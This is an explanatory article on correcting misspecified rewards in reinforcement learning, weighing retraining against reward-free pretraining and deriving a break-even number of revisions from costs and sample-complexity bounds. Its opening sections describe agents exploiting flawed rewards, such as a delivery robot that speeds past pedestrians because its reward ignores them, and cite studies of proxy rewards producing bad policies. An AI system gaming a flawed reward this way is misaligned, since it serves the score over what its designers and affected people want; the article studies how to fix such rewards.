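# How many reward corrections it takes for reward-free pretraining to pay off

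## What is being compared when a wrong reward has to be corrected?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying things out and collecting numerical rewards. A designer writes the reward function that sets these rewards. Designers often get it wrong, and the agent scores well while doing something nobody wanted. The designer then has to correct the reward function and obtain new behaviour to match. A reward revision here means replacing a wrong reward function with a corrected one while leaving the environment unchanged.

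One way to correct a wrong reward is to train again after every revision. Another is to train a model once, before the revisions, to learn how the environment behaves without any task reward. The model can then return a policy for whatever reward comes later. Training such a model usually takes more resources than a single round of ordinary training, so it is worthwhile only if enough revisions follow. The break-even count, N*, is the number of revisions at which both approaches use the same total resources.

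*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard setting, the Markov decision process, in the form used here. At each moment the environment is in some state s. For a delivery robot, the state might include its position and speed and the positions of the people around it. The agent takes an action a, such as turning the wheels, and the environment moves to a next state s′. The triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities that govern transitions. A reward function r gives each transition a number, which for simplicity depends here only on the state the agent reaches. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of future rewards, where a reward that comes t steps after the first is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ lies between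 0 and 1. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

### How a reward can be wrong

This section uses an invented example, with invented numbers, of a robot that carries parcels along pavements and through lobbies. Its designer rewards speed toward the destination and slightly penalises hard braking. After training, the robot is quick, but it brushes past pedestrians at full speed because the reward gives it no reason to take a detour to stay a metre away from them.

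In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguish the proxy reward, which the designer wrote, from the true reward, which would capture what the designer wants. They sort mismatches between the two into three types. In misweighting, both rewards contain the same considerations in different proportions, as would happen if the parcel robot lost points for getting close to people, but too few. In an ontological error, the proxy uses the wrong quantities to capture the goal. They put a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost in this category, and the parcel robot's reward belongs there too because it leaves people out. In a scope error, the designer measures the right thing in too few places, such as the robot's distance from people on pavements but not in lobbies.

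Some reward flaws do no damage. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxy rewards for traffic control, pandemic response, glucose control and an Atari game, and only five produced policies that did badly on the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) helps to explain why by defining a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. A reward with the wrong values does no harm as long as it still ranks the better behaviour highest.

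Bad behaviour doesn't prove a bad reward, either. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a small teaching example in which an agent walks into a pit under two different pit rewards. Heading for the nearest pit is the optimal policy when the pit reward is above about 7.8. At +20, the agent learned that policy in all ten runs, so correcting it takes a new reward. At +5, the agent also went for the pit, but only because it was under-trained, so it needs more training.

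Sometimes the fault is in the environment, such as a simulator bug that the agent exploits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates this case from a flawed reward because the remedy is to change the environment, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The distinction affects how much pretraining is needed, because a model that learned the old transitions becomes outdated when the transitions change, but not when only the reward does.

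### Retraining and pretraining, step by step

Under retraining, the designer revises the reward and runs a learning algorithm on it, starting from either random weights or the earlier policy (a warm start). The algorithm collects any new transitions it needs from the robot or its simulator. The designer then watches the new policy and decides whether the reward is right. If it isn't, the designer repeats the process, and each round takes environment steps, compute and elapsed time.

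Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, describe the same loop for rewards that come from human preferences: train a policy, let it act, ask people to compare the results, update the reward, and train again. They consider the loop impractical where acting in the environment is expensive or unsafe. They add that when each training run is slow, designers may gather preferences in larger batches to reduce the number of runs, and may then need more human labels in total.

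In reward-agnostic pretraining, engineers first collect transitions without rewards, using any exploration method, and train a model on them. The designer supplies a reward only after this training, either as a formula or as a set of states with a reward label on each. A short calculation turns the reward into a list of numbers, the task vector z, and the model returns the policy for it, π_z. When the reward is revised, the designer repeats only the short calculation.

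*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) defines a zero-shot policy as one obtained through elementary computations, with no further learning or planning. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "behavioural foundation model" for a pretrained model that returns approximately optimal zero-shot policies for a large class of rewards. The ban on planning excludes world models, which learn to predict the next state. A world model needs no rewards in training, but it has to search through imagined futures afresh for each new reward.

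In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) pretrained a behavioural foundation model in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The real robot then acted on new reward functions without retraining.

### Why a model trained without the reward can serve it

The environment's dynamics do not depend on the reward. Changing what a robot is rewarded for does not change the length of the pavement or how likely a pedestrian is to step sideways.

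Fix a policy π, and let M^π(s, a, s′) stand for the expected discounted number of future visits to state s′ when the robot starts in s with action a and follows π from then on. The expected return, which the literature writes as Q, is then

Q(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a, s′) · r(s′), summed over all states s′.

Each visit to a state earns that state's reward, so the return is visits times rewards. M^π depends on the dynamics and the policy, and the designer's wishes enter only through r. The return is also linear in r, so adding a penalty lowers this policy's return by the penalty times the discounted time it spends in the penalised states. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) contrasts ordinary model-free methods, which distil future rewards into a value function or a policy, with a multi-step model, which distils future state transitions.

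Linearity lets us evaluate one fixed policy under any reward, but revising the reward usually changes which policy is best, and the best achievable return is not linear in the reward. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) gives an example with two equally good targets, where the optimal values for reaching the nearer one are not a weighted sum of the optimal values for each. The model therefore has to represent many policies and the future visits of each, and most environments have far too many states to list.

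Barreto and colleagues introduced successor features, which shorten the list. They describe each state by a few numbers, the features φ(s), and write the reward as a weighted sum of them, r(s) = φ(s)·z. The model then learns ψ^π(s, a), the expected discounted total of each feature under π, and the return becomes ψ^π(s, a)·z. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change. When prices change, z has to be updated, but the model doesn't have to relearn how the production line works.

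Later versions supply the policies too. During pretraining, the algorithm draws many random task vectors z and trains a single network, which takes z as input, to act well on each reward φ(s)·z. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, call this "pseudo reward-free" because it uses made-up rewards. It probably requires a lot of training upfront, because the network has to learn to act well across a whole space of rewards, most of which no designer will ever ask for.

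Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward representations remove the need to choose φ by learning the features and the policies together. The method trains two functions, F and B, so that the product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) approximates the discounted visits to s′ under π_z, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. B serves as the features, and F as their future totals.

Fitting z with given features is ordinary linear regression. The designer takes stored states, labels each with the revised reward, and picks the z that makes the average squared gap between r(s) and φ(s)·z as small as possible:

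z = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ(s) r(s)],

where E is an average over the stored states. With forward-backward representations, z is simply the average of r(s)B(s). Touati and colleagues labelled 10,000 states per task in most of their tests, with task vectors of 50 numbers. In practice, as Sikchi and colleagues note, a task vector has hundreds of components and the policy network has millions of parameters. A revision changes the hundreds and leaves the millions alone.

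All this treats the revised reward as certain. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) states that the framework's main assumption is that the reward is fully known when the designer computes z.

### The parcel robot, revised

The robot has three features: its speed toward the destination in metres per second; closeness, which is 1 when a person is within a metre and 0 otherwise; and braking, which is 1 during a hard stop and 0 otherwise. The first reward is speed minus half a point for braking. The revised reward also subtracts 2 points for every step within a metre of a person. Three stored states are enough to fit z.

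| Stored state | Features φ(s) | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, nobody near | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Full speed, person within a metre | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Half speed, hard braking, nobody near | (0.5, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle label changes. Regression gives z = (1, 0, −0.5) on the first labels and z = (1, −2, −0.5) on the revised labels. Using thousands more states would not change either z, because both rewards are exact weighted sums of the features.

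Suppose the model's policies include one that cuts through a crowd and one that goes round it. With γ = 0.9, a feature that equals 1 at every step has a discounted total of 10. Let the discounted totals of the three features be (9, 4, 2) for the route through the crowd and (7.5, 0.5, 1) for the detour. Under the first task vector, the crowd route earns 9 − 1 = 8 and the detour 7.5 − 0.5 = 7, so the robot goes through the crowd. Under the revised one, the crowd route earns 9 − 8 − 1 = 0 and the detour 7.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 6, so the robot goes round. The correction changes the robot's choice without changing the totals or any network weight.

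The robot switches between these two routes at a penalty of about 0.29, so a correction of 0.2 would have changed z but left the robot in the crowd. The designer would then have had to revise the reward again, which takes one more regression with a pretrained model or one more training run with retraining.

In the nearest published equivalent, Touati and Ollivier added forbidden positions after pretraining by setting z to the B-vector of the goal minus a multiple of the B-vectors of the forbidden positions. The agents reached their goals and avoided the forbidden positions without retraining, though their path in the game Ms. Pac-Man was not optimal.

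Correcting a reward by refitting z depends on the stored data. If the robot never came near anyone while collecting transitions, closeness is 0 in every stored state, and no labelling of those states can determine its weight. Touati and colleagues warn more generally that these methods will not cover tasks too different from the behaviour in the data. Refitting also works only if the designer has left the behaviour in question to be set by z. For physical safety, Li and colleagues instead trained penalties for outcomes such as joints at their limits into the humanoid's policies, so the penalties apply whatever reward comes later. This is sensible for a robot that can damage itself, but anyone who later found one of the penalties wrong could not remove it just by refitting z.

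### Rewards that the features cannot express

Suppose the designer now decides that closeness is fine at a standstill, and that the 2-point penalty should apply only when passing people at full speed. That penalty is the product of speed and closeness, so no weighted sum of the three features equals it. Regression still returns a task vector. With four equally common states, and ignoring braking, the fit gives speed a weight of 1/3 and closeness a weight of −2/3.

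| State | Reward the designer wrote | Reward after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, nobody near | 1 | 0.33 |
| Full speed, person within a metre | −1 | −0.33 |
| Standing still, nobody near | 0 | 0 |
| Standing still, person within a metre | 0 | −0.67 |

The designer wrote a correct reward, but fitting it to the features produced a misspecified one, in the strict sense that it ranks outcomes in the wrong order. Under the fitted reward, standing quietly beside somebody scores worse than racing past them.

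Sikchi and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a reward is orthogonal to the features, so its projection is zero and the model gets no information about the task. Features that describe the state accurately can still be inadequate. In the maze tests of Touati and colleagues, the coordinates (x, y) gave the agent's exact position, but successor features built on them could not solve goal-reaching tasks because no sum of the form ax + by singles out a spot in the middle of a room.

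Touati and Ollivier proved that a forward-backward representation gives an optimal policy for every reward if F and B are trained perfectly, but this requires long enough vectors. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as the environment has state-action pairs, and that with fewer, the errors in predicted value are arbitrarily large for some rewards. A real robot's states and actions are continuous, so no finite vector is long enough.

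An approximate fit can still be useful. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) shows that performance guarantees are possible even for rewards that no weighted sum of the features can equal. For successor features, the error bound of Di Ventura and colleagues has a separate term for the part of the reward that φ(s)·z misses. If that part is small, it adds little to the performance gap (the shortfall against a policy trained for that reward alone), but more training on the same features will not remove what it adds.

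A designer who can guess which features later corrections will involve can do better by training B on those features alone. Touati and Ollivier trained B on the agent's position alone in Ms. Pac-Man, and their theory then covers any reward that depends only on position, linear or not, within the limit set by the vector's length. For the parcel robot, the designer could train B on speed and clearance. This would handle the full-speed penalty but wouldn't help if the next correction concerned noise.

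## How is the break-even count calculated?

To find the break-even count, write down the total bill for each approach and solve for the number of revisions at which the bills match. The calculation here assumes that both approaches end with equally good policies. Zero-shot policies are usually weaker, and charging for that raises the count. Five quantities enter the bills:

- N is the number of reward revisions that follow the original reward.
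- C_first is the cost of training the first policy, on the original reward.
- c_f is the cost of training a policy for one revised reward, from random weights or from a warm start. If revisions differ in cost, c_f is their average.
- C_pre is the one-off cost of reward-agnostic pretraining.
- c_z is the cost of one zero-shot policy, which means labelling stored states with the reward and fitting the task vector.

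A designer who retrains pays C_first once and c_f for every revision, or C_first + N·c_f in total. A designer who pretrains pays C_pre once, and then c_z for the original reward and for each revision, or C_pre + (N + 1)·c_z. At the break-even count the totals are equal:

C_first + N*·c_f = C_pre + (N* + 1)·c_z

Moving the N* terms to one side and dividing gives

N* = (C_pre + c_z − C_first) / (c_f − c_z).

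The numerator is how much more the pretraining designer has spent by the time both designers have a policy for the original reward. The denominator is how much pretraining saves on each revision. N* is therefore the number of revisions it takes for the savings to equal the extra spending.

Often a designer considers pretraining only after the first policy has misbehaved. C_first is then spent whatever happens next, and nobody needs a task vector for a reward already known to be wrong. The choice is between N·c_f and C_pre + N·c_z, so

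N* = C_pre / (c_f − c_z),

where N now counts from the revision that is due.

Other fields use this shorter formula. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) applies it to language-model agents, where the one-off cost is collecting demonstrations from an expensive model and the saving comes from running a cheaper one afterwards. Buss, Day-Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Fast Calorimeter Shower Generation via Multi-Geometry Pre-training*, apply it to particle physics. They pretrain a model to imitate a slow simulation of particle detectors, then fine-tune it for each new detector. They note that N can count design iterations when engineers keep changing a single detector, which is close to a designer repeatedly changing a reward.

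### A worked example

Take the cost of one training run from scratch as the unit. Suppose that pretraining costs 20 units, the first policy costs 1 and each task vector costs 0.01. These numbers are illustrative. If the designer trains from scratch after every revision, c_f is 1 and

N* = (20 + 0.01 − 1) / (1 − 0.01) = 19.01 / 0.99 ≈ 19.2.

After 19 revisions, retraining has used 20 units and pretraining 20.2. After 20 revisions, the totals are 21 and 20.21, so pretraining has used fewer units in total from the 20th revision onward.

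If a warm start halves the amount of retraining, c_f is 0.5 and N* = 19.01 / 0.49 ≈ 38.8. Pretraining then reduces total training from the 39th revision onward. If the designer has already trained the first policy, the two break-even counts rise to 20.2 and 40.8, because pretraining no longer avoids that first run.

Dividing pretraining steps by the number of tasks the model could serve doesn't give a break-even count, because it can greatly understate the steps per task when only some of those tasks are requested. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) divides pretraining steps by the number of possible goal locations in a set of rooms and gets roughly 65 to 75 steps per goal. That figure applies only if someone eventually asks for every goal. A designer who asks for eleven policies has to divide all the pretraining steps by eleven,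 however many other policies the model could have returned.

### Steps, compute and elapsed time

All four quantities have to be in the same unit. Environment steps measure how much data the agent collects. Compute measures processor use, often in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). Elapsed time measures how long people wait. For example, one robot-policy training run in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) took 9.82 hours of elapsed time on four GPUs, which is 39.29 GPU-hours of compute.

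The ratio of pretraining resources to retraining resources also differs between measures, so a single project can have several break-even counts. The table extends the illustrative example. It assumes that pretraining runs eight times faster on eight times as many machines, while each ordinary training run stays on one machine. It also assumes that the company already has enough driving logs for pretraining but collects new data for each retraining run.

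| Cost measure | C_pre | C_first | c_f | c_z | N* | Pretraining is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 19.2 | the 20th revision |
| Elapsed time | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.5 | the 2nd revision |
| Environment steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | the first policy |

The extra machines shorten the wait but don't reduce the compute. Giving each retraining run the same eight machines would bring the elapsed-time count back to roughly 20. Parallel hardware can only help a designer who retrains up to a point, because the designer has to watch one policy before writing the next reward. Pretraining can also start before anyone has written a reward, in which case some of its elapsed time doesn't hold anyone up.

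Pretraining on existing logs requires no new data. Retraining may not either, if the designer can relabel the logs with each revised reward and train on them. Data collection then gives no reason to prefer either approach, but training still takes compute. In one set of experiments, Jeen trained only on existing data, and each single-task run still took about four hours on one GPU.

Measurements from the detector project of Buss and colleagues show the same spread. Pretraining took 852 GPU-hours, training a model from scratch for one detector took 304, and fine-tuning took 125, so the break-even count is 852 / (304 − 125), or about 4.8 detectors. Simulating the training data took 683 processor-hours for pretraining, 63 for a detector trained from scratch and 0.6 for a fine-tuned one, which gives a count of 10.9. The simulation count is higher because pretraining needed nearly eleven times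 the simulation of a single detector trained from scratch, but less than three times the GPU time.

Buss and colleagues don't report a count in elapsed time, but it can be estimated from their GPU numbers. They used twelve GPUs for pretraining and four for the other runs, so pretraining took about 71 hours and the other runs about 76 and 31 hours. That gives a count of about 1.6 if the detectors come one after another. The estimate is rough because it leaves out simulation time, and the paper also lists a 24-hour limit on the four-GPU runs, which is hard to reconcile with 76 hours.

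A break-even count based on elapsed time can also vary a lot between tasks. *SUN* (2026) compares human operators, who produce robot demonstrations by remote control, with a trained controller that produces them about ten times faster. Counting the controller's training time, it puts the break-even point at 225 to 854 successful demonstrations, depending on the task.

The number of gradient updates is a poor substitute for any of these measures, because some updates take more compute than others. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, runs of 121,250 updates took between 36 and 47 GPU-hours, depending on the configuration and the version of the code. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) describes adapting a video-generation model with 3,000 updates, after which each task needs 10,000 further updates instead of 30,000. Nobody measured how much compute an adaptation update takes relative to a later one. The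 adaptation breaks even within one task if its updates take no more compute than the later ones, but it would need three tasks if each took twenty times as much.

When data and compute both cost money, the designer can combine their costs into one budget. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) uses C + δ·D, where C is compute, D is data and δ is the price of a unit of data in units of compute. The paper also shows that data and compute can partly replace each other, since an algorithm that makes more updates per transition needs fewer transitions but more compute. A designer should therefore choose the cheapest mix before setting c_f.

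In the worked example, suppose the steps for one training run count as 3 units of compute, as they might on a real robot. C_first and c_f each rise to 4, while pretraining on existing logs still takes 20. The break-even count falls to about 4.01, so pretraining has the lower total from the 5th revision. If pretraining needed 20 runs' worth of fresh data instead, C_pre would be 80 and the count would return to 19.

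### Costs that are often left out

Research papers usually report the cost of the final training run. A designer has other costs too, and has to put each one in the right term of the break-even calculation.

| Cost | Term under retraining | Term under pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting transitions | C_first, and c_f if a revision needs new data | C_pre |
| Hyperparameter search | C_first, and c_f if repeated | C_pre |
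| Failed and discarded runs | C_first and c_f | C_pre |
| Reward labels | C_first and c_f | c_z |
| Evaluating each policy | C_first and c_f | c_z |
| Sharing with other projects | Usually no effect | Divides C_pre |

The break-even count depends on whether the cost of collecting data is included. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) designs workflows for language-model agents by learning from expensive searches on earlier tasks. Five earlier searches cost $112.50 in total, a new search costs $22.50, and a transferred design costs $0.004. The break-even count is about 5 if the cost of the earlier searches is included, and 1 if that money is treated as already spent. For the parcel robot, a sensible rule is to count data collection as a pretraining cost only when the company would not otherwise have collected the data. Trips made purely to explore would count, but ordinary delivery logs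 would not.

Searching for hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and repeating failed runs can multiply the amount of training several times. If finding good settings takes three full pretraining runs in the worked example, C_pre rises from 20 to 60 and the count rises to 59.6. Repeated runs can also favour pretraining. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) compared their pretrained model with policies trained separately for each reward, using the best of five training runs for each separate policy. A designer who did this after every revision would need five runs each time. With C_first and c_f at 5, the count in the example falls to about 3. If the designer also pretrained five times, the count would return to 19.

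Published totals can overstate the compute needed as easily as single runs can understate it. Jeen's core experiments on small datasets used about 110 GPU-days, or 660 times the compute of a four-hour run. Most of that went to comparing methods across many datasets and repeats, which a designer with one robot doesn't need to do.

Labelling states with rewards is quick when the reward is a formula. Tirinzoni and colleagues relabelled 100,000 stored states for each new reward in about 7 seconds, then inferred the task vector in about 3 seconds. Labelling can take much longer when people have to do it. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* that standard practice uses 50,000 labelled states, which would take almost 14 hours to label at an illustrative one second each. Their alternative lets the agent choose what to try next as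 it learns the reward, and in three simulated bodies it matched the standard method within about 5,000 environment steps. This method needs fewer labels but uses environment steps, so c_z is greater than zero when measured in those steps. Retraining needs rewards too, so labelling affects the saving per revision only if one approach needs more of it than the other.

Evaluation often doesn't change the break-even count. Tirinzoni and colleagues, for example, averaged each reward score over 100 episodes. If testing a policy costs the same however the designer obtained it, that cost adds equally to C_first, c_f and c_z and cancels out of the formula. The days a designer spends watching the robot before noticing what is wrong cancel in the same way. Both costs still reduce the percentage that pretraining saves, because they raise the total cost with and without it.

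Sharing a pretrained model lowers the count because several projects can split C_pre. If four projects use the model in the worked example, each project's share is 5 units, and each breaks even after about 4 revisions instead of 19. Tirinzoni and colleagues released their pretrained models, so another team working with the same simulated humanoid needs almost no pretraining of its own. Sharing works only if the environment is the same. A team may also need the data behind a shared model to fit task vectors, and Rupf and colleagues point out that this data may be proprietary or unavailable.

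### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input of the worked example at a time. The starting count is 19.2.

| Change | New N* |
|---|---|
| C_pre from 20 to 40 | 39.4 |
| C_first from 1 to 2 | 18.2 |
| c_z from 0.01 to 0.02 | 19.4 |
| c_z from 0.01 to 0.5 | 39 |
| c_f from 1 to 0.5 | 38.8 |
| c_f from 1 to 0.1 | 211 |
| c_f from 1 to 0.02 | 1,901 |

The break-even count rises almost in proportion to C_pre. Buss and colleagues reduced their count from 4.8 to 0.3 detectors by pretraining on 2.5% of the data, although the smaller model did worse than the full one when they had little data for fine-tuning. C_first has little effect when C_pre is many times larger, but it has a large effect when the two are close, because the numerator is then near zero and pretraining breaks even almost at once.

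The cost of a task vector barely affects the break-even count when it is a small fraction of the cost of retraining. But in the detector project, fine-tuning cost 41% as much as training from scratch. If fine-tuning had been free, the count would have been 2.8 instead of 4.8.

The count is most sensitive to c_f, especially when c_f is already low. Two examples from statistics show how much it can change the count. In both, researchers could fit a model separately to each dataset or train a neural network once to do all the fitting. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) models pairs of stars, and a typical separate fit takes about 45 hours on 80 processor cores. Training the network takes about as many runs of the star model as one such fit, so the break-even count measured in runs is about 1. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) includes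 a toy problem on network data, where 500 separate fits took 33 minutes, or about 4 seconds each. Training took 38.85 minutes, so the break-even count is about 590. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) also reports a range of break-even points, from fewer than five datasets to dozens.

A designer who can retrain with few resources, by any method, may therefore need hundreds of revisions to justify pretraining. An error in c_f also changes the estimate more when c_f is low. With c_z at 0.01, mistaking a c_f of 0.02 for 0.03 halves the estimated count, from 1,901 to about 950.

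If pretraining uses more resources up front, it can break even only when c_f is greater than c_z. If the two are equal, each revision uses the same resources either way and the initial gap never closes. If c_f is lower, the gap grows with every revision. When the reward is a formula, c_f is unlikely to be as low as c_z in compute, because few training runs finish in the seconds it takes to fit a task vector. This is more plausible in human time, if people label the states by hand and a warm start can learn from fewer labels than the regression needs.

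The formula still returns a number when c_f is below c_z, so the designer should check the signs of the numerator and denominator separately. If the numerator is negative and the denominator is positive, pretraining uses fewer resources from the first policy, as in the environment-steps row above. If the numerator is positive and the denominator is negative, pretraining never uses fewer resources. If both are negative, N* is positive but has the opposite meaning, because pretraining uses fewer resources at first and retraining uses fewer in total after N* revisions.

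## What do sample-complexity theorems imply about the count?

Theorists have proved sample-complexity bounds, which describe how much data an agent needs before it can act well, for small, idealised environments. Some bounds apply to an agent that trains on one known reward, and others to an agent that explores without a reward and receives one later. Dividing the data needed in the second case by the data needed in the first gives a break-even count, the number of rewards at which both approaches need the same amount of data.

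Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues set out the modern version of the problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They did so partly because designers often write rewards by trial and error, and rerunning a learning algorithm from scratch on each version can waste a lot of data.

### Exploring first and choosing the reward later

The setting has two stages. In the exploration stage, the agent runs for a number of episodes and records its states and actions, but sees no reward. In the planning stage, the designer supplies a reward, and an algorithm computes a policy from the recorded data, without collecting any more.

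Four quantities appear in the bounds:

- S is the number of states.
- A is the number of actions.
- H, the horizon, is the number of steps in an episode.
- ε is the accuracy, the largest acceptable shortfall between the policy's expected total reward and the best possible one.

Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, without discounting, so the total lies between 0 and H. With H = 20, an ε of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 0.05% of the maximum total. The sample complexity is the smallest number of episodes needed to keep the shortfall within ε with high probability. Theorists call such environments tabular because S and A are small enough that a computer can store a separate entry for every state and action. Most of the results below allow the transition probabilities to change from one step of the episode to the next.

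An agent that acts at random can take exponentially long to reach some states, so it has to explore deliberately. For each state and step, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and runs an ordinary learning algorithm to maximize it. With 1,000 states and 20 steps, this takes 20,000 learning runs. The agent then follows the resulting policies in random order and records what happens. The analysis can ignore states that every policy reaches with probability below ε/(2SH²), because they hardly affect the return. In the planning stage, the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting the recorded transitions and plans in the estimated environment.

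*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) works forward through the episode instead. At each step, its algorithm uses the data so far to estimate how often any policy would visit each state-action pair. It then looks for the mixture of policies that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of these frequencies. A logarithm drops steeply near zero, so a mixture scores badly if it rarely visits a pair it could reach. The algorithm collects the main dataset with the best mixture. When the reward arrives, it plans pessimistically, subtracting a penalty from the value of any action with few records.

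In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) keep the pessimistic planning but find the exploration policy in a single learning run. In each episode, their algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1/(c + n) for each action in each state at each step, where n is the number of times the agent has taken it and c is a constant. Rarely tried actions earn larger rewards, so the agent keeps seeking them out. The average of all the policies in the run becomes the exploration policy. A single run takes less data than many separate ones because the algorithm reuses what it learned in earlier episodes instead of estimating the transitions again for each new target.

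### How much data each guarantee takes

The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Rewards the data must serve | Episodes that are enough | Episodes that the worst environments require |
|---|---|---|
| One, known in advance | H³SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |
| Polynomially many, fixed independently of the data | H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε | H³SA/ε² |
| Any reward | H³S²A/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |

"Polynomially many" rewards means no more than some fixed power of S, A and H. Reward-agnostic exploration collects data for a set of rewards limited to that size, while reward-free exploration collects data for every possible reward.

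The term H⁴S²A/ε is the amount of data that Ridel and Cohen's algorithm uses to find its exploration policy. It falls below the main term when ε is under 1/(HS), or 0.00005 for 1,000 states and 20 steps. The algorithm of Li and colleagues has the same main term, but Ridel and Cohen put its extra term at H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε. Even with only two actions, that term exceeds the main one until ε falls to about 10⁻¹⁴ for the same number of states and steps.

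Preparing for any reward takes S times as much data as training on one. Steier (2025) attributes this factor in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* to the need to cover every state that a later reward might make important. This can't be the whole explanation, because reward-agnostic algorithms also explore all the states that matter, yet the main term in their sample complexity has no extra factor of S.

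The proof by Jin and colleagues suggests that the factor comes from how precisely the agent has to learn the transition probabilities. They consider a state where each action leads to one of many final states with almost equal probabilities. An agent with one known reward only has to estimate the average reward of each action. An agent that has to be ready for any reward must learn the probability of reaching each final state, which takes about S times as much data. Jin and colleagues put about S such states at the ends of a branching tree, so the agent has to learn a separate set of probabilities at each one.

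Ridel and Cohen extended this construction to prove the lower bound in the last row of the table. They let the agent wait before it enters the tree and made the probabilities depend on when it enters, which multiplies what it has to learn by about H. Their bound matches what the best known algorithms achieve and settles a conjecture that Li and colleagues had discussed. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the bounds for one reward and for any reward both shrink by a factor of H, so their ratio is still S.

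### Dividing the bounds

Suppose that a designer who retrains collects H³SA/ε² fresh episodes for every reward, including the original. Dividing the reward-free bound by this amount gives S. Steier has already published this result, putting the crossover at roughly as many rewards as there are states. Dividing the reward-agnostic bound by the same amount gives 1 + HSε. If the rewards meet the conditions of both bounds, the designer can use whichever is lower, so the break-even point is of the order of

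min(S, 1 + HSε) rewards.

This formula is an original calculation that divides published bounds, not a theorem from any of these papers. It covers only data.

With S = 1,000, H = 20 and ε = 0.01, the reward-agnostic bound gives 1 + 200 = 201 rewards and the reward-free bound gives 1,000. The number of actions cancels out. These figures include the original reward, so N* is 200 revisions under the first bound and 999 under the second. If the designer has already trained a policy on the original reward, these rise to 201 and 1,000.

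*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) proved another bound for a fixed set of rewards. Its method needs H⁵SA/ε² episodes and has no separate term for finding an exploration policy, so its break-even point is about H² rewards. This can beat the other two bounds when the horizon is short and the designer doesn't need much accuracy. The next table keeps 1,000 states and 20 steps and varies ε.

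| Accuracy ε | Fixed rewards, Ridel and Cohen (1 + HSε) | Fixed rewards, Zhang and colleagues (H²) | Any reward (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4,001 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,001 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 201 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 21 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 400 | 1,000 |

Ridel and Cohen's count falls when the designer demands more accuracy, because the data needed for retraining grows with 1/ε², while the data needed to find an exploration policy grows only with 1/ε. At very high accuracy, exploring for many fixed rewards takes little more data than training on one.

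A better algorithm might also reduce the count at lower accuracy, where Ridel and Cohen note a gap between their bound and the best known lower bound. With an algorithm that avoids the extra term, pretraining for a fixed set of rewards could break even after about one revision at any accuracy. For arbitrary rewards, the count of S can't fall this way, because the lower bound rules it out in the worst environments.

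The missing logarithms could change these counts a great deal. Ridel and Cohen's bound includes the cube of ln(SAH/(δε)), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With four actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 19 and its cube about 6,700. If the bound for retraining included the same cube, the factors would cancel and the count would stay at 201. If it included only one power of the logarithm, the count would rise to about 72,000. Both bounds also contain constants that the papers don't specify.

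The formula is more useful for seeing how the count changes with the size of the environment than for predicting the count itself. For an environment with 1,000 states and four actions, the bound for a single known reward is 320 billion episodes, far more than anyone would run.

### Corrections come after the data

A reward correction can violate the condition behind the smaller bounds. Li and colleagues assume that the rewards are independent of the data. Their proof first shows that planning rarely fails for one fixed reward. For m rewards, they make failure on each one m times less likely, which keeps the total chance of any failure the same. This adds only log m to the bound, so many fixed rewards need little more data than one.

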